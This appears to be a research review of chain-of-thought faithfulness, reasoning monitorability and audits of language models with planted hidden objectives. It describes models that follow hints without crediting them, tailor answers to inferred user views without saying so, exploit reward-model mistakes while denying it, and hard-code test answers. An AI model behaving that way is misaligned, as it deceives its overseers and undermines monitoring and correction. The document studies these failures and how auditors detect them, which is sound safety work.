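Language models can also explain their answers in writing, and most users have no other explanation. Lindsey and colleagues compared one such explanation with a trace of the model's activations. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

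The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed two parallel paths and no carrying. One path estimated the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other determined the last digit, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

An intervention in the model supports the path for the last digit. The 6-and-9 feature is also active when the model completes the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

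Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain sums by imitating its training text, which describes the school method, and it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters until the answers came out right.

This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model processes it as input when writing the answer, so it can be part of the computation that produces the answer. Many researchers therefore treat it as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that about a quarter of the papers it examined did so, including 16 of 42 on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

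### The same question twice

Researchers can test a chain of thought by planting a cue in the prompt, much as they test other explanations by planting faults. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits the design to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading cues to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

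In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the design to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The researchers used six kinds of hint and multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Suppose a program asks a model which metal has the highest melting point: (A) iron, (B) tungsten, (C) gold or (D) platinum. It first asks without a hint. It then picks a wrong option at random, say D, and asks again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor who is an expert in chemistry believes the answer is D."

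| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | What the researchers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| B | B | The hint did not change the answer |
| B | A | The answer changed, but not to the hinted option |
| D | D | The model already preferred the hinted option |
| B | D | The model followed the hint |

The researchers read the chain of thought only in the last case. The model might have written that it was deferring to the professor, or that laboratories use platinum for crucibles because it withstands great heat, so the answer must be D. The remark about crucibles is true, but it didn't cause the model to change its answer from B to D.

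According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it followed a hint, and DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, mentioned it in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that rewarded following the hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so training did not encourage the models to mention the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes other training that rewarded correct results, in which mentions of hints became more common at first but soon levelled off.

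### Results by type of hint

Young repeated the experiment on 498 questions with 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint to reach the answer. A second procedure searched for words that pointed to the hint, such as "professor", counted any match as a mention, and sent only the remaining cases to three other language models.

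| Hint | Cases where the model followed it | Credited, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Credited, according to the word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata lists this option | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
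| The automated grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The chains of thought cited hints about the grader or a stolen answer key as reasons for the answer more often than they cited a professor's opinion or the model's own earlier answer. But the two procedures give very different results for how often the professor hint was credited. A likely reason is that the chains of thought nearly always mentioned the professor and then gave other reasons for the answer. A reader would know that the hint was there, but not that it had determined the answer.

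Chance also affects the figures, because almost any change to a prompt can change the answer when the decision is close. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the target option to position A. It produced 186 switches in 5,976 attempts, or about 3%, and some of these may have been accidental. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only 11% of answers. If 3% would have changed to the target anyway, more than a quarter of those 650 cases were accidents, and in those accidental cases the reasoning was correct to leave out the hint. Accidental switches matter much less for the stolen answer key, which changed 54% of answers.

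DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of Young's cases, nearly twice its rate in the original experiment. Young's hints were more explicit. For example, Young stated the grader's expected answer in plain English, whereas Chen and colleagues had put it in computer code. A rate of 25% or 75% therefore applies only to a particular model and set of hints. Among Young's models, the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was almost unrelated to the number of parameters active for each token.

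A rough keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question may leave little room for reasons. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

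### Preferences found in an email

Models increasingly work with material they fetch through tools, such as emails or documents. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters where a cue comes from. The study used 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6.

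One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model receives a cue to the user's politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue may be a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model must infer them. Gema and colleagues counted only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. They checked whether its answer matched the user's preference and whether its chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the cue.

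If F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision, then the share of answers with *unstated tailoring* is

F · (1 − V).

For example, if half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, the result is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A low V does little harm in a model that rarely follows the cue, as was the case for two of the models when the cue came from a tool.

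In all 15 models, V was lower for cues from a tool than for the same words in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for summaries. Unstated tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with tools. Each model that the researchers checked could read the cues well enough to identify the preference more than 80% of the time. Instructing the models to credit their sources narrowed the difference between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common for cues in the user's message.

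The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates. Language models judged both the reasoning and the answers. A second judge reproduced the main findings but gave a higher V for every model.

Researchers who plant cues can find only the omissions they think to test for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues that needs no cue. They asked models whether X is greater than Y and, separately, whether Y is greater than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave reasons each time. At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, and a general tendency to say "yes" would explain both answers better than the stated reasons do.

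### A true account or useful evidence

The hint experiments show that a chain of thought can be incomplete, not that what it contains is false. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test doesn't distinguish between the two. Any short text must leave out most of a computation that runs across many parts of a network at once. They found that, on questions that require several steps, many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half in some models.

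This is a fair objection to calling every omission unfaithful. It is weaker when the hint decided the answer, because someone who asks why the model chose platinum mainly wants to know about the professor. Passing the hint test also needs careful interpretation, because a chain of thought that credits the professor passes even if every other sentence in it misdescribes the computation.

A hint can also act through the written reasoning. As a model writes, it makes many small choices, such as which option to examine first and when to stop checking. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that hidden information can nudge these choices, and that the resulting text is hard to fault by looking for logical gaps. In the example, the model might recall several facts in favour of platinum and never recall tungsten's melting point. The written reasoning would then help produce the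 answer without revealing that the hint had steered it.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing that reasoning. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. How much it changed depended strongly on the task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* summarises later work in which only a few stretches of the text affected the answer, and the answer often didn't depend on the content at all. A model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026).

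A chain of thought (CoT) can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR prefers to see the text as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning, not as a story about the model's reasoning. A mathematician's rough notes show which approach she used, even though they don't record why she tried one approach before another.

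How much the chain of thought adds depends on the question. Gema and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, estimate from each answer whether it had been tailored to the user. Its AUC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could also read the chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought raised the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message and made no clear difference for cues from tools. Anthropic reports a more favourable result on a different question, judging that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects the model's later behaviour well. Reasoning could reflect what a model does next and still leave out why the model chose that action.

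### Reasoning too long for a single pass

The way transformers work gives a stronger reason to value the text. To produce each token, the model runs its layers once in order, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The result of a late layer can return to an early layer only as a written token. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text.

Suppose a network has 40 layers, and each step of a problem takes at least one layer and needs the result of the step before. The network can do at most 40 steps between one written token and the next, so a problem with 200 steps needs at least four intermediate tokens.

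The number of steps isn't always obvious, because a network can do many things at once. Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions, but adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, takes only ten rounds. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore define the depth of a computation f by its shortest possible arrangement:

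depth(f) = min over circuits C (longest path through C).

A circuit here is a diagram of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, that computes f without growing unreasonably large. The *opaque serial depth* of a model is the greatest such depth between two points that people can read, such as one written token and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, it is at most

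11,322 + 20 · log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to the limit.

Some evidence suggests that models rely on their written reasoning for hard problems. Under widely believed mathematical conjectures, circuits of low depth cannot solve some planning problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, including one by METR, that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reports that answers depend more on the chain of thought when the problem requires more computation.

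The argument doesn't cover the omissions in the hint experiments, because choosing the professor's answer takes very few steps. How much reasoning a model can do in a single pass is also uncertain. An upper limit of 11,662 elementary operations doesn't translate into a number of human reasoning steps, and the true depth may be lower.

Even when a reasoning step has to pass through the text, people may not be able to understand it by reading the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect chains of thought to be readable mainly because models first learn to imitate human writing. Later training that puts pressure on the text can make it less informative.

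The argument also depends on the model's design, because a model could pass its activations from one step to the next without turning them into words. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) find that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, roughly in line with the number of layers, but that passing activations this way could increase it greatly. They count text as readable if the model learned those tokens from human material and still uses them as text. They deliberately leave out the effects of ordinary later training, so a model with a low depth could still write reasoning that nobody can follow.

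Diffusion language models such as Steerling-8B are harder to classify because they revise a whole stretch of text over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the depth of a Google diffusion model. If people can read the intermediate drafts, its depth is about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they can't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which is usually 12 to 16 and can reach 48.

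### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a second model can infer facts about Astra's behaviour from Astra's chain of thought. Some of the tests resemble the hint experiments, because the second model has to work out whether an inserted cue changed Astra's answer.

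OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the relevant evidence. More of Astra's chains of thought are empty or nearly empty. Among longer chains of thought of equal length, most but not all of the difference between the two models disappeared. On one set of health questions, a cue shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave grounds that appeared unrelated to the cue. Astra's final answers to those questions still mentioned the cue more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so someone who read only the chain of thought would have missed evidence that the user received.

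OpenAI told Axios that it hadn't intended Astra to write out its reasoning less often (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The company disputed a press report that a new technique had made the model's reasoning less transparent. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to become even harder to monitor.

OpenAI's account doesn't support the idea that Astra writes less because its network is much deeper. Sheffield and colleagues quote the company's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its present models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra has room for at most about twice as many unwritten steps as GPT-4 had, and it may write less because it uses that room better. The system card is consistent with this, since it describes Astra as having both less need and less tendency to put its reasoning into words.

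## Audits of language models with a planted objective

A model's written reasoning may leave out why it gave an answer, so an auditor needs other ways to find out what objective the model has learned. A chatbot that agrees with its users may have learned to help them, or only to give answers that get high scores. Researchers test whether auditors can tell such objectives apart by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate.

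Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes such a test. The planted objective concerned *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

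The model put chocolate in omelettes and exploited reward-model mistakes that it knew only from the documents. Reward models supposedly score both habits highly, and nothing else connects them, so the researchers were confident that the model had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly favor. The model didn't admit this when asked.

### Four teams and one model

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three of them could search a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, each team was shown one of the model's odd habits and had to explain its cause and list other habits with the same cause. The three teams with training data correctly attributed the habit to errors in the reward models and identified the 52 habits, but the team without the data failed.

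The breakthrough came when teams found the small set of documents about reward models. They could then read the list of mistakes there or ask the model what it knew about the subject. Ordinary questioning had already given the teams some clues. The model had many odd habits, and it rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the opening words of its answer, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

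Interpretability's contribution is harder to judge. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recurring features. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found the documents just as well without the model, by putting the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The team's result therefore does not establish that the autoencoder extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

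The autoencoder did better when the starting point was an omelette recipe that included chocolate. A search for similar documents returned only more recipes, which did not explain the chocolate. Some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe represented reward-model mistakes, and switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

Even this result depended on Anthropic having trained the autoencoder on the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe later work by Bricken and colleagues, in which automated auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on those documents and failed with one that had never processed them.

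A ready-made autoencoder may still offer clues. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Simple questioning methods didn't reveal it. One autoencoder feature was active when the model added needless decimal places or film recommendations, and when it processed the planted documents. In the original Llama model, however, this feature responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry, so no one would have suspected it from its usual label. The researchers also already knew the objective when they searched, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

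### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Four teams are too few for comparing methods, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain settings.

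Each behaviour exists in four models, for a total of 56 models. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model resists questions about its behaviour more strongly than the other.

The investigator can chat with the model in all 13 configurations and has one extra tool in 12 of them. The investigator writes up to 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. A run succeeds if another language model judges that at least one guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times per model, which makes 896 runs per configuration.

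Several tools let the investigator have the model continue plain text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer the investigator has started. In the assisted versions of these tools, a helper model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results. Petri is a separate program that tests a model in simulated conversations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
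|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The 58.0% is an average of very different results across models. Assisted plain-text continuation found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. The overall average implies a success rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The models trained on documents learned their behaviour in a way that closely resembles continuing plain text, which probably explains much of the gap.

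Five of the tools read or change activations. Their average effect also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how strongly it resisted questioning.

| Source of the behaviour | Resistance to questioning | Average change compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | lower | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | lower | within 1 point |
| Documents | higher | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | higher | −3.8 points |

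On the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar split for a newer method that examines how planting the behaviour changed a model's weights. It did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents but hardly beat the baseline on the others.

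Individual cases are more favourable to interpretability. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. With two of the assisted prompting tools, the investigator found it in 15 runs each. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools.

### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

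Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator, by checking whether a tool's output contained the right clue. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's results.

One problem was that the investigator didn't use the tool enough. In two thirds of the runs where unassisted plain-text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it. On behaviours that the assisted version found reliably, the unassisted version succeeded in only about 15% of runs.

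A tool can also distract the investigator from better leads. Researchers changed some models' activations to make them more honest, but these models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. When it had Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often. In half of the runs with summaries, it went on to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviours.

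An investigator can have relevant evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but the investigator called it sycophancy. Some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial similarly failed to draw the right conclusion from heat maps.

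A more capable investigator might narrow this gap. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the assisted tools helped mainly by doing work it could have done itself.

### Auditors with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the objective from the 2025 game. They gave an automated auditor a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without any training data. Auditors with other tools but no natural language autoencoder succeeded less than 3% of the time.

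These figures look poor beside AuditBench's 58.0%, but the tasks are very different.

| | 2025 game | AuditBench | Natural language autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | four human teams | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Models investigated | 1 | 56 | 1 |
| To succeed | explain the cause and list the habits | describe one behaviour in ten guesses | show that the model knows its habits exploit reward models' mistakes |
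| Training data | three teams of four | none | none in the 12% to 15% result |
| Success | three teams of four | 35.5% with chat, 58.0% with the best tool | 12% to 15% |

If a model's planted behaviour were adding chocolate to recipes, an AuditBench investigator would succeed by reporting it. In the other two tests, that finding would be only the first clue to the planted objective. Natural language autoencoders helped the auditor connect such habits to reward models, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found.

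Natural language autoencoders did better than other tools on the same task, which is a fairer comparison. But the auditor had some help that it wouldn't have with an unfamiliar model, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model mistakes. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer included individual habits but never mentioned reward models. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the old rules undervalued it.

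Access to training data still made a large difference. An auditor that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the planted documents almost at once, and natural language autoencoders did not improve its results. It did worse when it could search data from every stage, apparently because it searched the later stages, where it expected the fault to originate.

### One behaviour, several objectives

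A model that adds chocolate to every recipe may have learned to score well with reward models, to please users who like chocolate, or simply to add chocolate. All three objectives predict that it will add chocolate to an omelette. An auditor can tell them apart only where their predictions differ, as with the lesion and the sticker. Anthropic created such a situation by leaving some mistakes out of the second stage of training. A model that had only learned to add chocolate would not be expected to exploit those mistakes.

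*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer an objective from behaviour. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply it to language models and show how uncertain the result is. They describe a text o by a list of numbers φ(o) and assume that the objective is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(o). They then compare an answer o⁺ from a model trained towards the objective with an answer o⁻ from the model before that training. The probability that the objective favours o⁺ is

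P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])),

where α is a fixed scale.

Suppose there are just two features, harmlessness and politeness, and α is 1. The table gives P for three possible objectives.

| Weights (harmless, polite) | Both features rise by 1 | Harmlessness rises by 1, politeness falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1, 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0, 2 | 88% | 12% |

If harmlessness and politeness always rise together, no amount of data can separate the three objectives. Researchers call such an objective *non-identifiable*.

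Bou and colleagues therefore infer a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best estimate:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) p(θ).

A wide distribution over possible objectives shows the auditor that many objectives fit the data. In the main test, the true objective was known because the reward came from a program that scores toxic language. Each of five rounds added data and narrowed the distribution. Training a new model on the objective inferred in the first round produced broken, evasive text that avoided toxic words. Training on objectives from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent.

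The training result is better evidence than the narrowing, because the distribution can look narrow even when the data haven't separated the objectives. To make the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues treat the uncertainty in each weight as independent of the others. In the example, data in which both features always rise together would fix the sum of the two weights but not how it divides between them. If each weight starts with a variance of 1 and the data reduce the variance of the sum to 0.01, the true variance of each weight is still about 0.5, but the independent approximation would put it at 0.01.

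Training a new model on the inferred objective avoids this problem, but the test still compares behaviour, so two objectives that produce the same behaviour on all the test prompts would both pass.

### Planted and natural objectives

Researchers call a model with a planted fault a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. An objective that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find. Anthropic notes that a real model's fault may not be explained by any small set of documents in its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues add that brief training on one behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's activations, whereas a natural fault might be spread more widely. But some natural faults have a clear source. For example, Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to malformed training examples.

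Planting can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models into which other researchers had planted simple decision rules, such as when to buy a car. These models kept about 86% of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which did less damage.

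They then tried to recover the rules with the *logit lens*, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into words. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection, of 19 models, it also worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Damage to a model can therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is, and a narrow change can make it look better, so an AuditBench score could underestimate or overestimate how well a tool would work on a real model.

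Wang and colleagues judge realism by closeness to the original model. This suits a fault added to a finished model, but if an objective develops throughout training, there may be no sound version of the model to compare it with.

The ranking of tools may also depend on how much a model's answers reveal. *Pando* (2026) tested 720 models with planted decision rules. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every tool that examined their internals. Prompting tools may therefore have an advantage on AuditBench that they would lose on a model whose answers revealed less.

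### When an audit finds nothing

The value of a negative result depends on how often the audit would have found a fault that was there. Let p be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit and d the audit's detection rate. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The table starts from a probability of 10%, chosen only for illustration.

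| Audit | Detection rate | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, for AuditBench's animal welfare behaviour | 93.8% | 0.7% |
| Best prompting tool, all AuditBench models | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Chat, all AuditBench models | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Average tool, hardest AuditBench models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| Natural language autoencoder, planted reward-model objective | 15% | 8.6% |

A negative result from most of these audits should reassure a developer only slightly. A negative result is good evidence against the behaviour in the first row, which the investigator found in 60 of 64 runs, but poor evidence against undue deference to users, which it found in only 17 of 64.

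The table is also too optimistic because it assumes no false alarms. AuditBench can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, since all 56 models have a planted behaviour and the investigator always submits ten guesses. In a real audit, someone would have to decide whether any of the ten guesses was right. If the best prompting tool also flagged half of all sound models, finding nothing would lower the probability only from 10% to 8.5%.

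An auditor gains more from a different kind of tool than from another run of the same one, because two runs of the same tool tend to miss the same things. If they were independent, two audits with a detection rate of 58% would both miss a fault only 18% of the time. One AuditBench model praises everything that Anthropic's researchers show it and treats other people normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because the investigator seldom posed as an Anthropic researcher. When the model had to write the user's messages itself, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs.

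Auditors could also measure the detection rate on the model they are auditing. They would plant several behaviours in copies of it, include some unaltered copies, and give them all to investigators who didn't know which copies had been altered. This would also give a false-alarm rate, but the results would apply only to the kinds of fault that somebody had thought to plant.
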